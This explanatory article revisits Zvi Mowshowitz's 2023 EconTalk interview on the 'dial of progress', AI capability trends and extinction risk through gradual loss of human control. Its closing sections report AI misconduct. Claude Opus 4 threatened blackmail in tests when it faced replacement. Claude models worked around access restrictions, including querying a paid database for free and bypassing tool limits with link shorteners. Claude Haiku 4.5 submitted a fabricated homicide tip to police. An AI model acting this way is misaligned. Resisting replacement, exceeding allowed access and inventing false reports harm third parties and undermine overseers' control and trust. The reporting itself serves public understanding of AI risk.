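# Zvi Mowshowitz on EconTalk (2023): supporting technological progress while fearing AGI

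## What is this episode, and what prompted it?

EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023) is a 97-minute podcast interview about artificial intelligence and how people argue about it. EconTalk is a weekly programme on economics and related subjects, with an archive going back to 2006. The host, economist Russ Roberts, was then president of Shalem College in Jerusalem and a fellow of Stanford University's Hoover Institution. He recorded the conversation on 27 June 2023 and released it on 7 August as episode 905. Mowshowitz had published the essay *The Dial of Progress* earlier in June, and Roberts said at the start that he particularly wanted to discuss it.

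Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, worked as a trader, and won a wide readership during the Covid-19 pandemic with long weekly posts analysing new case numbers, studies and official advice. Early in 2023 he began covering AI in the same way. Roberts introduced his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, as a "fantastic, detailed, in-depth compendium" (EconTalk, 2023). Mowshowitz subtitled the instalment that followed the episode's release, *AI 24*, "Week of the Podcast". He does not build AI systems, so his judgements about the technology are those of a very well-read generalist who spends his days weighing other people's results.

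About the first 24 minutes cover what AI could do in mid-2023 and how fast it was improving. The remaining hour and a quarter covers Mowshowitz's fear that AI will lead to human extinction, and his theory about why the public debate over that fear is so shallow. He thinks many participants assume that everyone must be either for or against technological progress.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning called the CAIS statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many senior researchers, agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside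 pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the full wording.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Extinction risk is the chance that AI ends humanity. Mowshowitz uses "mundane risks" for AI harms short of extinction, such as lost jobs, deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people) and a loss of meaning in people's lives. These harms are mundane only in comparison with extinction, and some could be very large.

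Roberts had been discussing this subject on the show for months. In April he released an interview with Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist who considers AI a threat to humanity. In May he talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who expects AGI to kill everyone if people build it. He then talked to Tyler Cowen, who finds that argument unpersuasive. By 27 June he had also recorded an interview with Marc Andreessen, which he released in July.

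Cowen and Andreessen matter more than the other two because their writing prompted Mowshowitz's essay. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who co-authors the blog Marginal Revolution and has long advocated economic growth. Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and has urged Americans to build more of nearly everything. Cowen had answered the CAIS statement with a sceptical post, and in early June Andreessen published a long essay arguing that AI would save the world. Mowshowitz admired both men and agreed with them about most other technologies, but he thought these arguments were far below their usual standard and wrote *The Dial of Progress* to explain why.

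### How smart were the models?

In the EconTalk transcript, Mowshowitz calls the AI systems of the time "not so smart", though not zero smart either. That was a fair description of GPT-4. It also avoided two mistakes common among commentators in 2023, which were to treat chatbots as mere autocomplete or as experts.

It no longer describes the best systems, and EconTalk's own guests show how far opinion had moved by the start of 2026. When Cowen made his twentieth appearance that February, he and Roberts were no longer asking whether the models were smart. Cowen said he would vote for the leading AI models over most current political leaders because, on average, they gave better answers about governance (EconTalk, 2026). Roberts objected that governing is almost inherently a matter of trade-offs, and he did not expect AI to be good at those.

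### Would the jumps get smaller?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and each was a large advance on the one before. Mowshowitz told Roberts that he expected these jumps to slow. He spoke of a "4.5 style level", which suggests a smaller advance than the earlier ones.

Checking the forecast requires separating two stages of training a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training follows, and its most important part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. Progress can come from either stage, but in 2023 most discussion of scaling was about pretraining.

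Pretraining has a standard yardstick, called loss or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, and look up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

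loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), measured on part of OpenAI's code that it had kept out of training. The middle column below gives the scores from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score back into a probability, geometrically averaged over all the tokens.

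| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

This measure moved little between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, and here Mowshowitz's forecast did well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. The first runs from 2022 to early 2026 and shows log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year. At that rate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the same chart and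 found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He made an exception for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

GPT-4.5 is also the closest thing to a direct test of his phrase from 2023. OpenAI released it in February 2025. A few months later, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) listed it and xAI's Grok 3 as the two largest pretraining runs known at the time. Neither model seemed qualitatively much better than models that had used far less computing power, although GPT-4.5 did beat OpenAI's other models in many respects. Redwood Research added that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively.

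However, AI capabilities continued to improve in the year after the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures separately, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and a heavier use of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss cannot measure that kind of gain because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same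 pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of its four measures. For the fourth, an index built on WeirdML V2, a single straight line was the best fit. WeirdML V2 is a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not targeted such conditions in their recent reinforcement learning. If so, the gains of 2024 and 2025 were real but concentrated in what developers trained for, and Mowshowitz's expectation of slower general improvement was less mistaken than the headline index implies.

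Then progress in pretraining itself sped up. Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026, after which the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times the earlier rate. At this speed, a gain the size of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes about six months. Mowshowitz also dates the recovery to GPT-5.3 and calls the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

The cause is in dispute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that the METR report overlooks a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then in about March 2026 applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the default hypothesis. If it is true, the slow years were specific to OpenAI, and Mowshowitz was right about the lull even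 though there was no general limit to detect. The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki, also falls over time, which supports at least the general direction independently of OpenAI's data.

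### Could a model be creative?

Mowshowitz doubted that ChatGPT would come up with a metaphor like the "dial of progress" unprompted. Roberts asked whether it could be creative in the sense that mattered to him.

The strongest evidence since the conversation comes from Pachocki's post. According to overfeed.news's summary, OpenAI reported there that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-4, the company's strongest model when Roberts and Mowshowitz talked, had a log-perplexity of about 0.91.

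A groundbreaking result is one that nobody had before, so a model cannot simply have copied it from its training data. If creativity means producing something new that experts value, a model that produces such a result is creative, which answers the question Roberts raised. Hardly anyone predicted this from the trend in loss. In his post on the OpenAI data, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's observation that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

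Mowshowitz's own doubt was narrower, because it depended on the word "unprompted". Much of mathematics involves answering questions that someone else has posed, whereas the dial metaphor began a step earlier, when a reader noticed that two writers he respected were arguing strangely and wanted to know why. A computer can also check a proof, but no program can judge whether a metaphor explains Tyler Cowen. This matters because much of the recent progress has come from what Raschka calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The mathematical results therefore count against the general claim that models cannot create, but they don't settle Mowshowitz's more specific one.

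Roberts returned to something similar in the February 2026 EconTalk conversation. He said he had been using AI to keep track of the characters in the *Odyssey*, and Cowen replied that the harder skill was asking better questions about the poem, such as whether its author composed it orally or what people in that economy used for money. Roberts said he would ask the AI what the good questions were. Cowen agreed that one could learn the skill from the AI, but thought Roberts also needed to specify what the questions were for and ask how to follow them up.

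## What does the dial of progress claim, and does it explain the optimists?

Mowshowitz's explanation for the "bizarrely poor" arguments of Cowen and Andreessen is that both men believe public debate cannot handle nuance.

### How the dial works

The dial of progress is the idea that a whole society has one control for how freely people may act without asking permission, covering AI, energy, housing and everything else people build. Mowshowitz says that when the dial goes up, builders put up homes and power plants, scientists do revolutionary work and the economy grows, but some people get hurt or lose their jobs, inequality may rise, and life becomes harder to understand. When it goes down, construction and research stall, but society prevents some accidents and protects existing jobs. A believer in the dial thinks the losses from turning it down are far larger, and that a civilisation that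 keeps turning it down will eventually perish.

Nobody chooses the dial's setting, which is the sum of many small decisions. According to the one-dial theory, public debate can only push it up or down. Mowshowitz calls the two messages "Yay Progress" and "Boo Progress". Under the theory, any warning about one technology counts as a "boo", whatever its author intended, and so adds to restrictions on every technology. Believers in the theory may agree that the ideal policy would be to support progress in most fields and make a narrow exception for extinction risk, since people must survive to benefit from progress. But they doubt that the political process would preserve that exception. They expect the resulting rules to favour established companies and restrict everyday uses of AI without reducing the danger.

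Believers in the dial think they are losing the overall fight. Mowshowitz suggests that this has led them to see AI as their last best hope and to defend it whatever the risks.

The theory also explains careless argument. If listeners register only the direction of a message, the accuracy of any single point doesn't affect the result, and a believer in the theory should argue for progress in whatever way works. Mowshowitz calls this using "arguments as soldiers", which means defending every argument on your own side and attacking every argument on the other, regardless of merit. Someone who does this may sincerely think he is saving civilisation. He may even support AI safety work that stays out of the public debate, as Mowshowitz says Cowen has done.

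Mowshowitz calls the theory incomplete but thinks something like the dial exists. Despite his fears about AI, he would turn the dial up as far as it would realistically go if he controlled it. He argues that a prosperous and hopeful society would make better decisions about AI too.

### The Covid precedent

His main example comes from the first weeks of the pandemic. Robin Hanson, an economist and Cowen's colleague at George Mason University, proposed deliberately infecting young people with the coronavirus and isolating them while they were contagious. The young were much less likely to die of it, so he hoped controlled infection would reduce the total harm.

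On 31 March 2020 Cowen labelled an article about the Dutch lockdown "Hansonian Netherlands". The lockdown was weak enough to let large numbers of people catch the virus. Hanson objected that he had argued for infection combined with isolation, not for letting the virus spread unchecked. Cowen edited the label but maintained that Hanson's plan would have the same result in practice. He said that every proposal has to pass through politics and that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Hanson asked whether just allowing small groups to infect themselves would have this effect, because people would confuse his message with the case for doing nothing, and Cowen said it would.

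This exchange is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's reading of Cowen. Three years before the AI debate, Cowen judged a proposal by the crude version he expected it to become in politics. He also said so openly to the man who proposed it, which is quite different from making bad arguments on purpose.

Mowshowitz thinks the wider debate about Covid mostly became a fight between people who always wanted more precautions and people who wanted to return to normal. But he admits that advice about masks, surfaces, outdoor gatherings and especially risky activities such as singing became more sensible over time, and he credits the people who kept asking what each measure physically did. If persistence can improve the details even in a frightened and partisan debate, then people who believe in the dial and give up on details help make the theory true.

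One reader of the essay argued that a single dial exists only as long as enough people act as if it does. Another blamed the confusion over masks on the officials and commentators who simplified the message. Authorities could have explained that masks were scarce and that health workers needed them most, but people instead heard that masks did not work, and later that they did. In this reader's view, the mistake was to assume that the public couldn't handle the longer explanation.

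### Do restrictions spread between fields?

The essay's own premises count against this claim. If AI is the last field left open, society has restricted housing and energy while leaving AI fairly free, so there are at least two settings. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) draws a similar contrast. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, the sectors where he thinks government does most to keep new technology out, and praises the markets that brought cars, radios and mobile phones to nearly everyone.

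Readers of Mowshowitz's essay gave more counterexamples. Governments slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology as a whole. One reader wrote that American renewable energy projects wait about four years for approval, while China just builds its own. That suggests there is at least a separate dial for each country.

A defender could make the weaker claim that fields differ at any given moment, but the habit of demanding permission spreads, and a new field is free only until regulators reach it. This is plausible and would explain why believers feel so protective of AI, but Mowshowitz offers no data for it. Testing it would require checking whether restrictions in one industry make later restrictions in unrelated industries more likely.

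Andreessen does give evidence of restrictions spreading within a field. He draws on his experience of social media to argue that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once a platform has a system for removing the worst posts, he says, officials and activists demand that it remove more. He also cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much larger. This example supports the believer's fear that new rules end up favouring insiders, but neither case shows that a law about AI would make it harder to build a house.

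### Does the public hear only "more" or "less"?

Covid gives this claim some support, but Andreessen's own memories of the pandemic suggest that partisanship also shaped people's views. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that the two political sides swapped positions in the spring of 2020. People who had called border closures racist became the keenest supporters of Covid controls, for what he thinks were partisan reasons. Something similar happened later with vaccines.

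There were still two camps, as the one-dial theory predicts. But if Andreessen is right, party loyalty decided which way people pushed the dial, and the same person could push it both ways within months. An advocate of AI safety would then have reason to worry less about making people more cautious in general and more about which party adopts the cause.

One reader argued that if humanity really cannot tell one technology from another, as believers in the dial claim, then it cannot be trusted with ever more powerful ones and should turn the whole dial down.

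### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

The claim about Cowen and Andreessen themselves is the easiest to check, because their original texts are short and very different from each other.

In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, a Bloomberg column on the CAIS statement, Cowen says in a single clause that he does not think the current path of AI poses an extinction risk, which is the central question. The rest of the column is about politics. Many signers build AI themselves, so the public will ask why they don't stop. They can reasonably answer that someone less responsible might replace them, but Cowen thinks a campaign that has to explain itself is already losing. He also objects that too many signers live on the West Coast and too few in the Midwest or the South, and that they made no recommendations, whereas scientists who spotted an approaching asteroid would have specific ones.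 He faults their comparison of AI to pandemics as well, because the United States had not prepared for the next pandemic even after more than a million deaths.

Mowshowitz's complaint is fair, at least for this column. Someone worried about extinction would find almost nothing in it to change their mind, although Cowen has elsewhere given a reason for his doubts, that nobody has formally modeled the danger. The column also fits the one-dial theory in one respect, because Cowen judges a sentence by its effects and hardly discusses whether it is true.

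However, Cowen's main prediction conflicts with the theory. He expects talk of extinction to put national security officials in charge of AI, and he expects them to insist that American systems stay ahead of everyone else's. That would speed AI up, whereas a believer in the dial would expect such talk to slow it down.

Andreessen does argue about the danger itself. He writes that billions of years of evolution prepared animals and people to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Mowshowitz's short answer is that people will give it goals. Andreessen also asks what testable hypothesis the people who fear AI are proposing, and what would prove it false.

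Andreessen then compares those who worry about AI risk to an apocalyptic cult and adds that some of them earn their living as "doomers", though he had written a few pages earlier that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, caught another inconsistency. Andreessen calls AI infinitely patient and compassionate when it is tutoring children, but mere code when someone asks whether it might be dangerous. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he had no stake in finding the argument weak.

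The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a point-by-point reply to Andreessen. Andreessen argues that AI is safe because people build and control it, and Patel answered that the engineers behind Chernobyl did not want a meltdown either. He pointed out that the system Andreessen describes, which would help cure all diseases and reach the stars, is potentially more powerful than any human. Andreessen also says the greatest risk is China winning the race. Patel replied that much of the harm in that case would come from China's neglect of alignment, and that alignment is therefore a real problem.

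Patel's readers disputed some of this. One noted that Andreessen had written about augmenting human intelligence and had not predicted a superhuman mind. Another thought that China had more reason than anyone to work on alignment, because its government would not tolerate an AI that departed from the official line.

Mowshowitz chose not to write a rebuttal of this kind. He thought that if one side never meant its arguments to be sound, pointing out their flaws was "a waste of time, at best". He wanted to know why clever people were making such arguments.

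### Is it fair to look for a motive?

Roberts suggested on the episode that the optimists' arguments might simply be good ones, and said that explaining them by motive is a form of ad hominem, attacking the person instead of the claim. The objection is awkward for Mowshowitz because his essay accuses the other side of "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why they believe it. *The Dial of Progress* does much the same thing, though far more kindly. It says that the optimists' arguments are poor but gives little evidence. Patel and Jacobs did show this for Andreessen's essay, so in that case at least there are poor arguments for a motive to explain. In his own defence, Mowshowitz presented his theory as a guess and asked to hear what was really going on if he was wrong.

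Mowshowitz told Roberts that Cowen had denied arguing strategically. Such a denial normally proves little, since someone who was arguing strategically would have to deny it too. But Cowen's is more credible than most, because when he did reason this way about Covid, he said so in public.

In the June 2023 Stratechery interview, Thompson offered Andreessen three possible grounds for dismissing the danger: it does not exist, AI is inevitable anyway, or society cannot manage a sensible middle path, as Covid had shown. The third is very close to the one-dial theory, but Andreessen did not take it up. He said that he was trained as an engineer and starts by asking what a technology is, and that books about AI doom contain neither engineering nor testable science.

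Andreessen also defended his view in some detail. A well-known thought experiment imagines a superintelligent AI that turns the world into paperclips because someone told it to make them. Andreessen replied that a machine clever enough to defeat every safeguard would not be stupid enough to care only about paperclips. Thompson pointed out that Andreessen was also separating intelligence from motivation, since he expected great intelligence with no drives at all. Andreessen did not really answer this. When asked what evidence would change his mind, he asked whether today's systems were declaring themselves emperor of earth. These replies are weak, but they suggest that he believes the position he was defending.

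The same interview partly supports Mowshowitz's theory. Andreessen said he wrote the essay partly because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and the demands for regulation had gone so far that he "couldn't just let that continue". So he was trying to influence policy. For the theory to hold, this aim must also have made him careless about whether his arguments were sound, and the passages about cults are the best evidence that it did.

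### Other explanations

On the episode, Mowshowitz suggested a milder explanation, that the optimists may be relying on habits of thought that are usually right. This fits Andreessen's essay very well. Andreessen recalls that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics, and that experts predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s. By late 2019, he writes, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. Someone who has watched so many alarms turn out false will expect the next one to be false too and may not examine it closely, which would explain how they could make weak arguments without meaning to.

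Roberts himself suggested that people's views on AI may depend on whether they want to control what others do or hate such control, and that people tend to side with their group. Both explanations fit Andreessen, who warns of "thought police" and places AI safety in the same camp as the social media moderators he dislikes. They fit Cowen less well, since he writes that he does not see AI safety as a left-wing project and praises the humility of the people who signed the statement.

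Readers of the essay were blunter about Andreessen. One thought he simply reasons badly on a regular basis. Another said that a reputation as a champion of technology brings his firm start-ups and investors' money. The same reader asked how a believer in the dial could be a NIMBY, someone who opposes new building near his own home.

Cowen may simply think that stagnation is riskier than growth. A country that stops growing may become poorer, angrier and less able to defend itself. Someone who believes this can compare the risks and accept some danger from AI. A believer in the dial reaches the same conclusion, but this argument doesn't depend on what the public can understand.

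What the two men have said since 2023 gives some further evidence that they are sincere. In October of that year Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which calls technology "the glory of human ambition and achievement" and names regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among its enemies (Fortune, 2023). A believer in the dial would write a manifesto for technology in general, but so would anyone who sincerely loves technology. By April 2026 he was arguing that AI utopians and doomers both expect change to come too quickly, because a world of eight billion people is messy (a16z, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, 2026). A month later he told Joe Rogan that he still expected the long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, 2026). He has stayed optimistic for three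 years, and he has been willing to disappoint people on his own side about the timing.

Cowen's forecasts are harder to reconcile with the theory. In an interview with Patel at a 2024 conference on progress, he explained why he does not expect AI to cause explosive economic growth, and in 2025 and 2026 he continued to predict only a modest increase. If he supported AI as civilisation's last best hope, he would have good reason to promise more. He thinks human institutions and other bottlenecks will slow whatever AI makes possible, which may also explain why he worries so little about extinction.

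## Why does Mowshowitz make an exception for AGI?

Mowshowitz is optimistic about most of what AI will do. He considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable and expected systems like it to do a great deal of good. He told Roberts that even job losses worried him less than most people, because many useful jobs were unfilled and displaced workers would move into them.

The economist Ben Jones offers a related reason for optimism in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*. He argues that automation never takes over everything, because it always creates bottlenecks that only people can clear. But both arguments depend on there being some work left that people do better or more cheaply than machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left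 people free to move into more complex work. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would also take the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. They sketch a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, Mowshowitz's optimism about jobs could be justified for years, but only until about the point where AI becomes AGI.

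### From useful tools to lost control

Mowshowitz begins his case for extinction risk by noting that AI systems keep getting more capable, work faster than people, and can be copied by their owners. A company with a trained model can run as many copies as it has computers for, day and night, whereas each new human engineer takes years to train.

People then become the slow part of the process. If a manager has to approve every decision, the AI can act only as fast as the manager can read. That delay is worthwhile while the AI makes frequent mistakes. Once its judgement is better than the manager's, the approval step slows the AI down and may make its decisions worse.

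Owners also give AI systems goals and the tools to pursue them, because a system that finishes a job is worth more than one that explains how to do it. Mowshowitz noted in early 2023 that programmers were already trying to turn GPT models into agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. This part of his forecast came true. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that AI agents now have access to browsers, web forms and advertising accounts.

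Money, access to computers and not being switched off help with most goals, so a capable planner will tend to seek them whatever its final aim. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes small examples of this, in which Claude, the company's family of models, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In one case, according to Rijo, a model queried a state agency's database without paying. This is far less than hoarding money or computing power, but the model sought access that nobody had told it to seek, because its task required it.

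The last step in the argument is that companies, and perhaps countries, that defer less to people will outcompete those that defer more, and the cautious ones will have to follow or shrink. Mowshowitz concludes that control of the future will pass to AI unless people prevent it, and that most of the futures an AI might then bring about contain little that people value. He thinks people can reach this conclusion without a detailed forecast, just as someone who watched early humans master fire could have predicted that they would come to dominate other animals without knowing how.

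### Sudden takeover or gradual loss?

Yudkowsky's best-known fear is a sudden takeover, in which an AI becomes far more capable than people, hides its aims, and takes control before anyone realises what is happening. Mowshowitz takes this possibility seriously, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The danger that keeps him "up at night", as he described it on EconTalk, is a gradual loss of control. Even if no AI betrays them, people could hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take the decisions back.

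The two dangers, an AI revolt and a gradual handover to AI, call for different remedies. If every AI did what its owner wanted, none would revolt, but their owners would still compete to delegate to them. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* opens with his complaint that many people treat alignment as a "weird Boolean", either solved or unsolved. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual handover.

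They also give the fullest statement of the argument. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, but one funded by taxes on AI profits has much less. As AI replaces human work, people lose both their bargaining power and some of the income that lets them influence the economy through spending. Companies that profit from the change can then use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse.

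In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities. Extinction becomes plausible only in the second case, so someone could accept the competition argument and still doubt that everyone would die.

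### A worked example

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how quickly competition could work. Two firms start out the same size and share a market between them. One requires a person to approve its AI's decisions and the other does not. Because it acts faster, the second firm grows 10% a year faster, meaning that its size relative to the first rises by a tenth each year. After 20 years:

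relative size = 1.10²⁰ ≈ 6.7

market share = 6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 1) ≈ 87%

The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

| Yearly advantage | Relative size after 10 years | Relative size after 20 years | Market share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 87% |

Costly errors could erase the unsupervised firm's advantage over the supervised one. Mistakes that destroyed about 9% of its value each year would cancel a 10% annual advantage, as would a single disaster in the twentieth year that destroyed 85% of the firm. But these losses restrain the firm only if it has to bear them. If its AI harms customers or bystanders who cannot sue, the firm keeps growing, so much depends on liability. A law requiring human approval at both firms would remove the advantage, at least until a competitor appeared in a country without such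 a law.

The example also leaves out the cautious firm's most likely response, which is to drop its approval rule after a few bad years. Human control would then disappear much sooner than you would expect from the market shares. The fast firm's human owners could still bring back the approval step if they disliked the results, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would help much, since the AI's work may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee closely. They argue from incentives that companies with strict oversight would fall behind, and do not compare actual companies with and without it.

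In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out the ways societies fight back. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have historically organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička adds that beliefs about an event can have large effects before it happens, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. Fear of AGI might therefore set off a major social conflict before AGI exists.

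This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, and strikes, lawsuits and new laws would break the worked example. But Kulveit and colleagues did ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answered that the economic pressure would also weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would succeed. Its success may depend on whether it comes while employers and governments still need people's work.

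### Would greater intelligence bring control?

Roberts doubted that intelligence could do as much as Mowshowitz feared, because even a brilliant planner would face the limits that Friedrich Hayek and Adam Smith described. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner can collect it. Smith's "man of system" imagines that he can arrange people like chess pieces and forgets that each of them moves by its own will.

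This objection is strong against the idea of a single AI that centrally manages the world, but much weaker against the gradual version, which has no planner. Many AI systems would work inside many firms, each learning about its own customers and responding to prices, which is how Hayek thought knowledge should be used. The market could keep working well while the people in it became less and less important.

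Roberts also pointed out that mice survive alongside much cleverer humans. That is a hopeful example of survival, but mice have no influence over where people build cities or put down poison. They also need very little that people want. Many larger animals that competed with people for land did not survive, and humans need farmland and energy that an expanding AI economy could use for something else.

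The Amish seem more encouraging, since they chose to refuse much of modern technology and have kept their communities going. But they live in a country whose majority respects their property and defends the borders. Kulveit and colleagues use the less comfortable example of North America's Indigenous peoples, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence over the states around them. A community may be able to opt out of AI if the powerful let it, but a company whose customers can go elsewhere or a country with a hostile neighbour probably can't.

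Roberts thought that people misusing AI might be a larger danger than AI itself. He may be right about the next few years. But Mowshowitz's argument already includes misuse, because it assumes that somebody will give a powerful AI a bad or careless goal. Someone who fears misuse also has a reason to worry about how much power any one AI system gives its user. Mowshowitz puts extinction in a separate category because people can recover from most other disasters.

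### Do machines want anything?

Roberts objected, much as Andreessen had, that machines do not aspire to anything. Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend on machines having aspirations, because their owners give them goals, and sub-goals follow from those goals.

Tests have since produced behaviour that looks like ambition. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. The Jerusalem Post reports that it resorted to blackmail or other insider misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios. In one run the model learned from internal emails that it might be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

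Anthropic then largely fixed this problem. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored full marks on the test. The company believes the original cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. If so, Roberts was right that self-preservation is not built into machines, but a model can learn it from stories without anyone intending it, and developers then have to notice and remove it. The wider problem remains. More recent case studies from Anthropic describe models acting against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model.

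### Does AI obey explicit rules?

Roberts also suggested that norms might restrain AI. People follow many unwritten rules about honesty and decency, and AI systems learn from what people write. Mowshowitz said that AI is very good at obeying explicit rules. If he was right, the danger would come from whatever the rules don't cover, because competition rewards people for exploiting every gap.

One recent incident fits this description. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it came to a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade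 logins, purchases and anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions". Any decent person would have known not to submit a false tip. The website's spam filter caught it, and the police never received it.

Other incidents fit badly with Mowshowitz's claim. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Some of these restrictions were technical obstacles, not stated rules. For example, Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. A system that looks for ways around such obstacles is not obedient in the sense that would reassure Roberts, even if it arguably broke no instruction.

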